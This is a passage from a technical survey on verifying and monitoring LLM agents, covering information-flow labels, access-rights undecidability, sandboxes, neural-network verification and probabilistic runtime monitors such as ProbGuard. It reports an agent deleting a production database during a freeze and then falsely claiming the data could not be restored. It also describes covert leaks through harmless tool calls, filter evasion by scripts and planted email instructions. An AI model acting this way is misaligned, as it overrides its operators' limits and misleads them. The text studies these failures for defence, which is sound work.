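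MCPShield aims for finer tracking by giving each tool result the level of the server it came from and checking the level of every argument in later calls. But the language model writes those arguments, and nothing records which results each argument came from. The harness must either give everything the model writes the highest level in the model's context, which leads back to the two states above, or guess the level of each argument.

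### One context for every server

The same problem is worse for context isolation, because the results from every server normally go into one context. Suppose the payroll server returns a salary of 4,000 that will rise to 5,000, and the agent posts to the forum that somebody is getting "a quarter more". The two texts have no item in common, so the intersection in the formula is empty, even though information from the payroll server has reached the forum.

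An agent can even pass on information through its choice of a harmless call. It could ask a weather server about Paris if a confidential merger is going ahead and about London if it isn't. This violates the requirement that Acharya and Gupta state in words, that knowledge from one server not influence the agent's behaviour towards another. The formula doesn't detect the violation because it only compares texts.

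A monitor can't detect such influence either, because it observes only one run. A tester could rerun the language model with the merger called off and everything else unchanged, including the random choices. If the weather request changes, the tester has found an influence. Otherwise, the tester has ruled out only the effect of that one change. Tests within a shared context can reveal violations of context isolation but can't practically prove that there are none.

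A proof is possible if each server gets its own instance of the language model, with a separate context, and ordinary code passes only permitted values between the instances. CaMeL similarly separates its planner from the model that reads untrusted text. The weather instance then can't react to the merger, because nothing about the merger reaches it. However, no instance can freely combine what the servers return.

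Acharya and Gupta have not implemented MCPShield. They judged that its four layers address 21 of the 23 types of attack they list, which they report as 91 per cent coverage. They ran no attacks, and they state that the figure is theoretical. One of the 21 types is information from one server ending up in a request to another. To defend against it, MCPShield would have to follow information through the language model's reasoning, which they call intractable at a fine grain. Their figure of 34 per cent for the best existing defence comes from the same kind of judgement.

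### When tools and rights appear during a run

MCPShield assumes a fixed set of tools, but a server can announce that its tool list has changed, and the harness then fetches new definitions. Each new tool adds labels and steps that an earlier proof didn't include. This is harmless if the permission policy denies by default, because the harness refuses the new tool until someone writes a rule for it. Verification is harder when a run can also create permissions, for example when one agent can give another access to its tools.

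Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this case long before there were agents. Their state is a table with a row for every subject, such as a user or a process, and a column for every object, such as a file. Each cell contains the rights that the subject has over the object. Commands test for rights and then change the table. In a version for agents, an owner might share a tool like this:

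```
command share(x, y, tool)
    if   own in (x, tool)
    then enter call into (y, tool)
```

Commands can also delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. A right leaks if some sequence of commands enters it into a cell that did not contain it before. An owner can always share what it owns, so an analyst checking for leaks should first remove the trusted subjects from the table. In an agent system, the analyst would remove the user and keep the agents.

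Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide for every such system whether a right can leak. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* from Purdue University describe the encoding. Each square of the tape is a subject, and the symbol on the square is a right that this subject has over itself. Another right marks the square where the machine is working and shows the machine's current state. The right `own` links each square to the next. A machine instruction such as "in state q, replace X with Y, move right and enter state p" becomes a command:

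```
command move_right(here, next)
    if   (here, here) contains q and X,  and  (here, next) contains own
    then replace q and X with Y in (here, here)
         add p to (next, next)
```

If the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that could decide every question about leaks could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, and no algorithm can do that.

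Some restrictions make the question decidable again:

| Restriction on the commands | Can an algorithm always decide? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| They create no subjects or objects | Yes |
| Each makes only one change | Yes |
| They delete nothing, and each tests at most two rights | No |
| They delete nothing, and each tests at most one right | Yes |

Without creation, the number of possible tables is finite, so a model checker can search them all in principle. But even three agents, ten tools and one right give 2³⁰ tables, about a billion. Harrison and colleagues call the class with one change per command "not terribly realistic". Even creating a file and making its creator the owner takes two changes. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found and repaired an error in the original proof for this class, and another in an argument about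 a variant of the question, but the general result still holds.

A particular system can still have a proof even when the general problem is undecidable. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, the only command that grants the right to read a file requires the giver to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody ever gets it, no matter how many new files and users appear. The same induction works for agents. If no command available to an agent can add the right `call` anywhere, agents cannot extend their own access, however many tools there are.

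### Passing channels around

Process calculi contain a similar idea. In CCS, a process can use only the channels that its definition names. In the π-calculus, which Robin Milner, Joachim Parrow and David Walker developed as a successor to CCS, a message can itself be the name of a channel, and the receiver can then use that channel:

```
send(a, b).M  |  receive(a, x).send(x, report).H
      →  M  |  send(b, report).H[b/x]
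```

The left process sends the name b over channel a. The right process can now send over b, which it could not do before. Handles in MCP work similarly. If a handle alone is enough to use a basket, an agent that passes on the handle also passes on access, and a hijacked language model could include the handle in a call to the attacker's server. The shop can prevent this by also checking who makes each request.

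Processes in the π-calculus can create new channels and processes without limit, and what they can reach is undecidable in general, as is the corresponding question about rights. If the number of processes running in parallel stays bounded, a checker can often treat channels as interchangeable and search the finitely many patterns of which processes have access to which channels.

### A shell has a single label

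An agent with a shell can gain new abilities without new tools, because a shell takes a program as its argument. Willison (2026), in *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, recalls that MCP lost ground in 2025, when it became clear that an agent with a terminal could do most of the same things more flexibly. He has since returned to MCP, partly because its tools are easier to audit and control than a shell with internet access.

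In an LTS, every program the agent runs this way has the label `run_shell`, and a single step can lead to any state that a program can produce. If the harness blocks the email assistant's `send`, a script can still send the mail. A filter that searches the script for forbidden commands is easy to evade, because a script can assemble a command from fragments while it runs.

A cleverer filter cannot solve the problem completely. Rice's theorem, from 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The idea behind the proof is easy to see for a rule against deleting a database. Take any program P and write this script:

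```
run P in isolation
delete the database
```

P runs in isolation and can't delete the database, so the script deletes it if and only if P finishes. A perfect test for deletion would therefore also determine whether P finishes, which no algorithm can do for every P.

The theorem does not rule out imperfect tests. A filter can classify many programs correctly and reject all those it cannot classify, though this blocks some harmless ones. With a time limit of ten seconds, the harness could also run the program on a copy of the system first, but the result is reliable only if the copy and everything it communicates with behave like the original.

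### Eleven warnings in capital letters

An agent can break a rule that exists only as an instruction. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to SaaStr, Lemkin had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

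The app used a single database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was text in the language model's context, so the step that deletes the data was possible with or without it:

- *normal* —delete→ *deleted*
- *frozen* —delete→ *deleted*

A guard in the harness would have removed the second transition, but Lemkin found no way to add one. When he tried again to freeze the code on 20 July, the agent broke the freeze within seconds, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

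Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible". The agent's explanation that it had panicked is generated text and poor evidence of the cause. The agent's output also included the claim that Lemkin could not restore the data, but he then restored it.

Replit responded by separating the development and production databases. Its current documentation states that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads it through a read-only copy. This goes further than a freeze, because it removes the agent's delete step from every state. However, the agent can still affect production data indirectly. If it deletes a table from the development database, Replit applies the same structural change to the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit first flags changes that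 could remove data and asks for the user's approval, so the data's safety depends on how carefully the user reviews those changes. The separation also does not freeze the app's code, and SaaStr doubts that the planning-only mode Replit announced at the same time enforces a freeze.

### Checking effects at the operating-system boundary

A program running in a shell must make a system call to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. Linux has a few hundred system calls, and a sandbox can check each call and its arguments before the operating system carries it out.

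The modeller can then treat the program like the language model, as a component that may request any system call at any time. If the sandbox blocks every write outside the project folder, no program can write elsewhere. Rice's theorem does not prevent this proof, because the proof does not require predicting what a program will do. It does assume that the sandbox works correctly and that the program has no way around it, such as another service that writes files on request.

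Like other monitors, a sandbox may stop an agent only after part of the harm is done. System calls also reveal little about what an action means. Adam and colleagues point out that `write` can store a file, send data over a network or pass it to another program. If an agent is connected to a database, its system calls show only bytes going to an allowed address, whether the agent is reading one customer's record or deleting the whole table. The restriction then has to be in the database or in the agent's credentials, which is where Replit put it.

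A permitted effect can also be harmful because of what happened earlier. In another example from Adam and colleagues, a user asks an agent to copy a configuration file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. The file contains a private key, which becomes public. The researchers observed this with Claude Haiku 4.5. A sandbox without network access would prevent the leak, but they expect users to switch off such a broad restriction quickly. A sandbox that records whether the agent has read a secret, as fact s does for the email assistant, could block only the publication.

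With MCP, many effects take place on someone else's server, where a sandbox on the user's machine cannot check them. Adam and colleagues therefore ask tool developers to put a small sandbox around each effect in the server's code. The client sends the settings with each call, such as the only folder the tool may write to. In advance, a program analyses the server's code to list every effect the tool could have and check that each one goes through a sandbox and that the code does not alter the settings. The analysis avoids the limit in Rice's theorem by counting every effect that might occur, so the client may refuse a tool because of an unprotected effect that would never have occurred. The design protects against careless developers and hijacked language models, but not against an operator who tampers with the server's machine. In a first test on one existing MCP server, the analysis found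 effects that had no sandbox.

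## Verifying a neural network itself: the ACAS Xu aircraft controllers

Sandboxes, harnesses and monitors work without examining the language model, so no proof about them can show that the agent picks the right action among the permitted ones. To prove that, a checker would have to include the neural network in the system it checks. Researchers have done this for much smaller networks, most famously for a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft.

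### Forty-five small networks

ACAS Xu gives turning advice for an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. It has five inputs (the distance, two angles and the two speeds) and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

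Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances and angles vary continuously, so there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties for whole ranges of inputs at once. One of them says that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead:

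```
for every input x:
    ahead(x)  →  some other advice scores lower than "clear of conflict"
```

Here `ahead(x)` stands for a few inequalities on the distance, angles and speeds. As with Cedar rules, a solver proves such a property by showing that no input violates it.

### Splitting a unit into two cases

A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers, called weights, and adds the results to get a sum z. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units, which then apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). This function is the only nonlinear part of the calculation, and it has two linear cases. If z is at least 0, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Once the solver has chosen a case for every hidden unit, the question becomes a set of linear inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard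 algorithm, can solve.

Katz and colleagues illustrate their method with a network that has one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

```
h₁ = ReLU(x)        h₂ = ReLU(−x)        y = h₁ + h₂
```

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each hidden unit is between 0 and 1, but adding these bounds shows only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits h₁ into its two cases:

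- **h₁ active:** x is between 0 and 1, so −x is not positive and h₂ = 0. Then y = x, which is at most 1.
- **h₁ inactive:** x is between −1 and 0, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x. Then y = −x, which is again at most 1.

This proves the property for infinitely many inputs without listing any of them. (The network computes the absolute value of x. Katz and colleagues describe its output as always equal to its input, which is true only if x is not negative, as in their own example.)

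The case chosen for h₁ also determined the case for h₂, so the second unit needed no split. Avoiding splits is essential because 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The solver, Reluplex, splits a unit only after several attempts to repair its value have failed. It also keeps tightening the bounds on every unit. Katz and colleagues often found that after the solver had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds determined the cases for all the others.

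### Proofs, timeouts and a counterexample

Here are some of the properties they checked, in shortened form:

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 without an answer |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
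| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | counterexample |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that had appeared in simulations, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it.

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow, but 35 networks violated it. The researchers then decided this was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. So even a property made of simple inequalities did not express what people wanted at the first attempt.

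Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. Reluplex rounds numbers to run faster and checks that the accumulated error remains small, but Katz and colleagues state that this check does not guarantee a correct answer.

Each property concerns a single piece of advice, not a whole flight. Proving that two aircraft never collide also requires a model of how they move after each turn and what inputs the network receives next. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition, ARCH-COMP, for these closed-loop problems, in which a network controls a changing system. An agent is also a closed loop, because each tool result enters the context for the next call.

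### Why some networks defeat every known method

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem hard.

Their proof turns logical puzzles into networks. Take a clause such as "p or q or r", where 1 means true and 0 means false. One ReLU unit is enough to compute its truth value:

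```
y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r))
```

If all three are 0, then y = 0, and if at least one is 1, then y = 1. A puzzle with n clauses gets n such units, and a final unit adds up their results. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The total can reach n only if some choice of truth values satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding whether a network's output can reach n would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

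NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual networks are much easier to verify. The latest competition for network verifiers included a set of 100 networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them.

### Network verification in 2026

In that competition, VNN-COMP, each problem consists of a network, a range of inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A tool has to prove the condition or return an input that breaks it. The 2025 edition had 8 teams and 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 11 teams and 24 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular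 problems (93.8 per cent). Like most of the leading tools, it calculates bounds for all units on a graphics processor and splits cases where the bounds are too loose.

| Problem set | Weights per network | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
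| VGG16 (images) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| ViT (images) | 68,000–76,000 | 200 of 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those that Reluplex had left unanswered. The ACAS Xu proofs cover large regions of the possible encounters. The proofs for VGG16, a network with 138 million weights, are less general, since each shows only that small changes to some or all of the pixels in one photograph do not change the network's answer.

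The ViT set is closest to language models, because its two networks are small transformers, the type of network that most language models use. One tool, ACT, solved all 200 problems, and the next best solved 123. But the set excludes most cases with a counterexample, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly claims a property holds. On other sets, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition had at least one such answer. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they have no comparable check for a claim that a property holds. They hope to require checkable proofs.

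The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers among its 3,108 solved problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

### Ten to the power of 5,000 contexts

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, the number of different contexts is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

The set is finite but too large for any computer to list. Adding facts to a hand-written formal model also multiplies its states, but the modeller can leave out facts that don't affect the property. Nobody knows in general which tokens in its context a language model can safely ignore.

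Verifiers can prove properties of an ACAS Xu network even though it has infinitely many possible inputs, because the inputs are numbers and a few inequalities describe a whole region of them. The number of possible inputs alone therefore does not rule out a proof. Tokens, however, have no such order. No token lies halfway between "send" and "delete", and adding "not" can reverse a request.

The calculation is also larger, because widely used language models have billions of weights. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) point out in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN analyse a single pass through a network. A language model instead makes one pass for each token of its reply, usually picks the token at random according to the calculated probabilities, and adds it to the next input.

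*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that existing methods cover little of this. It tests whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent its input change slightly. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. A less cautious setting certified 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were wrong. The researchers chose the more cautious setting because it produced no errors in their tests, which is evidence that it is reliable but not proof. Replacing one word with another would change the input numbers by much more than 0.002.

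A proof about a network also covers only the weights it was made for. If the developers of ACAS Xu retrain a network to remove a counterexample, they have to prove all its other properties again, which now takes minutes. Every update to a language model would likewise invalidate any earlier proofs about it.

### "This email contains an instruction"

Even a perfect verifier would need a formula to verify. For an agent that reads mail, an obvious candidate is:

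```
the email contains a planted instruction  →  the model does not follow it
```

The right-hand side can be made precise, at least in part. For example, "the reply does not call `send` with an address outside the company" is easy to test. The left-hand side has no agreed formula over tokens. Consider three constructed emails:

- "Please forward the invoices to Anna."
- "The last assistant always forwarded the invoices to Anna."
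- "Beware of emails that tell you to forward the invoices to Anna."

The first is an instruction, but perhaps a legitimate one from a colleague to the user. The second gives no order, yet a model may act on it. The third contains the order only as part of a warning. A formula would have to account for who wrote the email, to whom, and what the user wants. There are finitely many emails up to a given length, so somebody could in principle list every one that counts as an attack, but the list would be far too long and people would disagree about many of its entries.

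Dropping the condition on the input does not help much. "The model never sends mail outside the company" is a precise rule, but a harness can enforce it without any proof about the model. Adding "unless the user wants it" makes the rule depend on the meaning of the input again.

The safeNLP problems use a geometric region in place of a set of sentences with the same meaning. One of the two networks recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which the network then classifies. To build the region, the researchers generated variants of a sentence, with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing, and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to verify is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

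This is a precise formula, and two tools settled all 1,080 cases, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. But a box may contain points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample need not correspond to anything a user could type. A new paraphrase may also fall outside the box, which the proof does not cover. Nor does the proof cover the language model that produces the numbers.

### Exact bounds for small models and short replies

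Some recent work gets precise results by tightly restricting inputs or outputs. Spieker and colleagues studied a tiny version of GPT-2, with 53 tokens, that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. Each part has six features with a few possible values each, so there are only 7,840 possible inputs.

For each test input, they built a Markov chain, a transition system whose steps have probabilities. Each state is the beginning of a possible plan, and the probabilities come directly from the network. A single state represents all unexplored plans, and it receives the probability of any token below 0.5 per cent and of any path that becomes too unlikely. The model checker PRISM then computes how likely the network is to produce, for example, a plan with its steps in the right order.

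The chain records how much probability it leaves out, so the result is a guaranteed interval. Suppose 90 per cent of the probability leads to well-ordered plans, 4 per cent leads to badly ordered ones, and 6 per cent is unexplored. Then the true probability of a well-ordered plan is between 90 and 96 per cent. Even if the chain contains no badly ordered plan, the unexplored part may contain one.

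The researchers checked 37,554 chains from eight versions of the network. One version got every test plan right when it always chose the most likely token, but it assigned over 9 per cent of its probability to other plans, which it could produce if it picked tokens at random.

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, apply a similar idea to five language models with 4 to 70 billion weights. They fix a single prompt and limit the reply to 16 or 32 tokens. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁶⁰ possible replies of length 32, but a few of them may account for most of the probability. BEAVER repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished reply. A checking program, which the paper calls an oracle, judges each finished one. At any moment:

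```
lower bound  =  probability of the finished replies that pass
upper bound  =  1 − probability of the finished replies that fail
```

In one experiment, the researchers combined requests likely to produce toxic text with system prompts written to encourage it. The average probability of a non-toxic reply was between 2.2 and 23.7 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, and between 68.4 and 90.8 per cent for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Verifying one prompt took about two minutes.

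These bounds are mathematically sound, but they cover only a narrow property. "Toxic" means that a particular classifier gives the reply, or any beginning of it, a score of at least 0.5, so the guarantee depends on that classifier's accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. They also call a prompt "safe" if at least 90 per cent of replies pass, which would be a poor standard for an agent that can issue refunds. The result holds only for the tested weights, the exact prompt, the raw probabilities and the chosen length. The number of likely replies grows quickly with length, and the method needs the raw probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

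A tool call is often short, so BEAVER could in principle bound the probability that a model proposes `send` in one given context. But part of an agent's context comes from strangers. If an attacker changes one word of an email, the model receives a new prompt and the old bounds no longer apply. Wadhwa and colleagues also estimate the share of risky prompts in a large collection by testing a random sample, but an attacker does not choose prompts at random.

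### What to assume about the model instead

A modeller who has no proof about the network can assume that the language model may propose any action at any time, as most of the earlier proofs do. Guarantees proved this way still hold after the model is retrained, but they don't cover anything that depends on the model choosing the right action.

A developer can also use a grammar to restrict the language model's outputs. Before the model picks each token, ordinary software sets the probability of every token that would break the grammar to zero. If a language model that reads untrusted mail can answer only "yes" or "no", the formal model needs just two possible steps for its answer, and a checker can try both. This proof, too, does not depend on the weights. The agent is less flexible because it cannot do anything the grammar leaves out. The grammar also controls only the form of an answer,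 so an attacker may still turn a "no" into a "yes" or influence any free text the grammar allows.

The remaining option is to estimate how the model behaves, from its probabilities or from records of what it did. ProbGuard does this with a Markov chain learned from an agent's runs. Unlike the other two approaches, an estimate can distinguish a model that almost always picks the right customer from one that often fails. It can also show that a run is likely to go wrong while every call so far is still permitted. But an estimate describes the situations it came from, so it may fail when the weights or the tasks change, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker who looks for the exceptions.

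## ProbGuard: a Markov chain learned from an agent's runs

In a Markov chain, every step has a probability that depends only on the current state, not on how the run got there. The probabilities of all steps out of a state add up to 1. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a run is to reach an unsafe state.

### A chain with three states

In this constructed example, an agent works on a task until it either finishes or leaks confidential data:

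```
working  —0.90→  working
working  —0.08→  finished
working  —0.02→  leaked
```

Let x be the probability that a run now in *working* eventually leaks. Either the agent leaks in the next step, with probability 0.02, or it is still working afterwards, with probability 0.90, and faces the same risk x again:

```
x = 0.02 + 0.90x
0.10x = 0.02
x = 0.20
```

A risk of 2 per cent per step therefore adds up to 20 per cent per run. In a larger chain, each state has its own equation, and the checker solves the equations together. It can also calculate the risk within a fixed number of steps. For example, the risk of a leak within the next ten steps is 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹), or about 13 per cent.

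Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a version of CTL, expresses requirements on such probabilities. The formula P≤0.05 [F leaked] means that the probability of eventually reaching *leaked* is at most 5 per cent, which is false here.

Small errors in the step probabilities can cause large errors in the result. If the true probability of a leak is 0.03 per step and that of continuing is 0.89, then x = 0.03 / 0.11, or about 27 per cent. An error of one percentage point in each step probability has therefore changed the result for the whole run by about seven points.

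### From recorded runs to a warning

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real agent, so ProbGuard estimates them from recorded runs. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Pro2Guard*, introduced the system under its earlier name. It works in four steps:

1. The developer writes a safety rule. For a household robot, it might be that the robot never stays out of the kitchen for longer than a time T while the stove is on.
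2. ProbGuard uses the yes/no facts in the rule as its abstract states. Here there are three facts (stove on, robot in the kitchen, time T exceeded), so there are at most eight states.
3. It translates each recorded run into a sequence of these states and counts how often each step occurs.
4. While the agent is working, it finds the current abstract state, looks up the risk of a violation from there, and intervenes if the risk is above a limit.

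Suppose 50 recorded runs of the three-state agent contain 500 steps out of *working*. The agent continues in 450 of these steps, finishes in 40 and leaks in 10. Dividing by 500 gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, which imply a 20 per cent risk that a run will eventually leak. This is the same as the share of recorded runs that leaked, 10 out of 50, so at the start of a run the chain provides no more information than a simple count.

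The chain becomes useful later in a run because it gives each state its own risk of a violation. Wang and Sun illustrate this with a rule against running a microwave with a fork inside. In their chain, the risk is 4 per cent at the start and 34 per cent once the fork is in the microwave. With a limit of 5 per cent, ProbGuard intervenes before the robot switches the microwave on.

For rules with deadlines, ProbGuard combines the chain with a countdown, much as Agentproof combines a graph with an automaton. Under one traffic rule, a car has 100 control cycles, or ten seconds, to start moving once the light is green and the road is clear. The countdown as defined reports a violation one cycle late. This hardly matters when the limit is 100 cycles, but under another rule the car must stop at a red light within two cycles, and the countdown allows three.

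ProbGuard can intervene by stopping the run or by adding a warning to the language model's prompt. A warning may not change what the model does, so it can't guarantee safety, even if ProbGuard's estimate is perfect.

### Tests in a kitchen and in traffic

Wang and Sun tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They learned the chains from 30 runs per task. Each limit in the table is the highest risk that ProbGuard tolerates.

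| Intervention | Risk limit | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the run | 70% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the run | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 30% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the run | 10% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the model | 10% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Under the strictest limit, stopping runs prevented 93.6 per cent of unsafe outcomes but also more than four fifths of task completions. Without a monitor, the shares of unsafe and completed tasks add up to 100 per cent, so it seems that no task counts as both. If so, about 87 per cent of tasks ended with neither outcome under the strictest limit, although only 41 per cent would have become unsafe without a monitor.

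Warnings worked better. They reduced the number of tasks with unsafe outcomes by 65.4 per cent and the number of completed tasks by about a fifth. The first version of the paper gives task completion as 80.4 per cent, but this is a percentage of the tasks the unmonitored agent completed, not of all tasks. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65.4 per cent in their survey as a reduction in unsafe actions, but it is a reduction in unsafe tasks.

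An exact rule might have done better on some of these hazards. For example, a harness can block an agent from switching on a microwave with metal inside without blocking anything else. Wang and Sun compare ProbGuard with the rule-based monitor AgentSpec on token use and the effort of writing rules, but they do not report AgentSpec's unsafe rate on these tasks.

Prediction is more useful in traffic, because a monitor that detects a collision only as it happens cannot prevent it. For these tests, Wang and Sun used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios that contained one. The researchers also counted false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios.

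| Risk limit | Time between warning and violation | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 30% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The limit that gave the longest warnings also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms did not help to tell dangerous runs from safe ones. The 70 per cent limit separated the two perfectly, but its shortest warning was 0.01 seconds, less than the 0.1 seconds that ProbGuard needs for one check.

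Wang and Sun attribute the false alarms mainly to strict limits. The scenarios may also have contributed, because the pair learned the chains from situations designed to produce violations, which could make ordinary traffic look more dangerous than it is.

### What "probably approximately correct" covers

Wang and Sun prove that, with enough recorded runs, a learned chain is probably approximately correct (PAC):

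```
Pr( |p_learned − p_true| ≤ ε )  ≥  1 − δ
```

Here p is the probability that a run satisfies the safety rule. "Approximately" refers to the permitted error ε, and "probably" to the chance δ that the error is larger because the recorded runs were unrepresentative. Wang and Sun use ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, so an estimated risk of 4 per cent is compatible with a true risk of 14 per cent.

The bound covers only the error from having a limited number of runs. It assumes that the agent behaves like a Markov chain on the chosen states, that the recorded runs are independent samples from the same distribution as future runs, and that the developer has correctly listed the possible steps. Wang and Sun say that the bound does not cover a poor choice of states.

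The number of runs needed depends on how strongly the chain magnifies small errors. For the household tasks, it ranges from 530 to about 100,000. The driving chains magnify errors much more, because the car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9 per cent of steps. Suppose a crash and a safe end each have an estimated probability of 0.00001 per step, which gives a 50 per cent risk of a crash. If the true probability of a crash is 0.00002 per step, the risk is 67 per cent, so an error of 0.00001 changes the result by 17 percentage points.

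For driving, Wang and Sun therefore use a weaker bound that needs only 185 to 1,016 runs. But its theorem covers the risk at the start of a run, while the monitor needs the risk in the current state, which may have occurred in only a few recorded runs.

Neither bound applies to the results in the tables, because each task or scenario had only 30 runs. Wang and Sun acknowledge this and say they wanted to test whether the monitor is useful with little data, not to certify the chains.

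### Three million clean runs

A developer can also estimate the risk without a chain, by running the agent many times and counting violations. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the measured share is likely to be from the true probability. With n independent runs, the chance of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives:

```
n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
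```

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, so n = ln(40) / 0.0002, which rounds up to 18,445 runs. Allowing an error of up to ten points reduces this to 185 runs, the lower end of Wang and Sun's range for driving. With 30 runs, the formula guarantees only that the estimate is within 25 points of the true value.

One percentage point is far too coarse for rare disasters. If an agent's risk of a violation is p per run, it completes n clean runs, meaning runs without a violation, with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is about −3. So 300 clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below about 1 per cent, and the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

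In the Soteria tests, an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.32 without guardrails, so three million such runs would cost $960,000. If one of them contained a violation, the bound would rise to about 1.6 in a million. Even at a risk of one in a million, an agent that handles a million requests a day causes one violation a day on average.

The runs must also be independent, which repetitions of the same task are not. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agent reliability, proves that an unbroken series of successes is more likely when runs share hidden conditions than when they are independent. For example, suppose an agent succeeds in 80 per cent of all runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of five successes in a row is 0.8⁵, or 33 per cent. But if the agent always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest, the probability of five successes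 in a row on a randomly chosen task is 80 per cent. Repeating ten tasks three million times therefore reveals little about how the agent would perform on an eleventh.

### History that the states leave out

ProbGuard's abstract states contain only the facts in the safety rule, so they leave out the user's request. After putting a fork in the microwave, a robot that was asked to heat the fork will probably switch the microwave on, while a robot that was tidying up probably won't. Both robots are in the same abstract state, so the chain gives both a risk of 34 per cent. More recorded runs would make this average more precise but would not separate the two cases.

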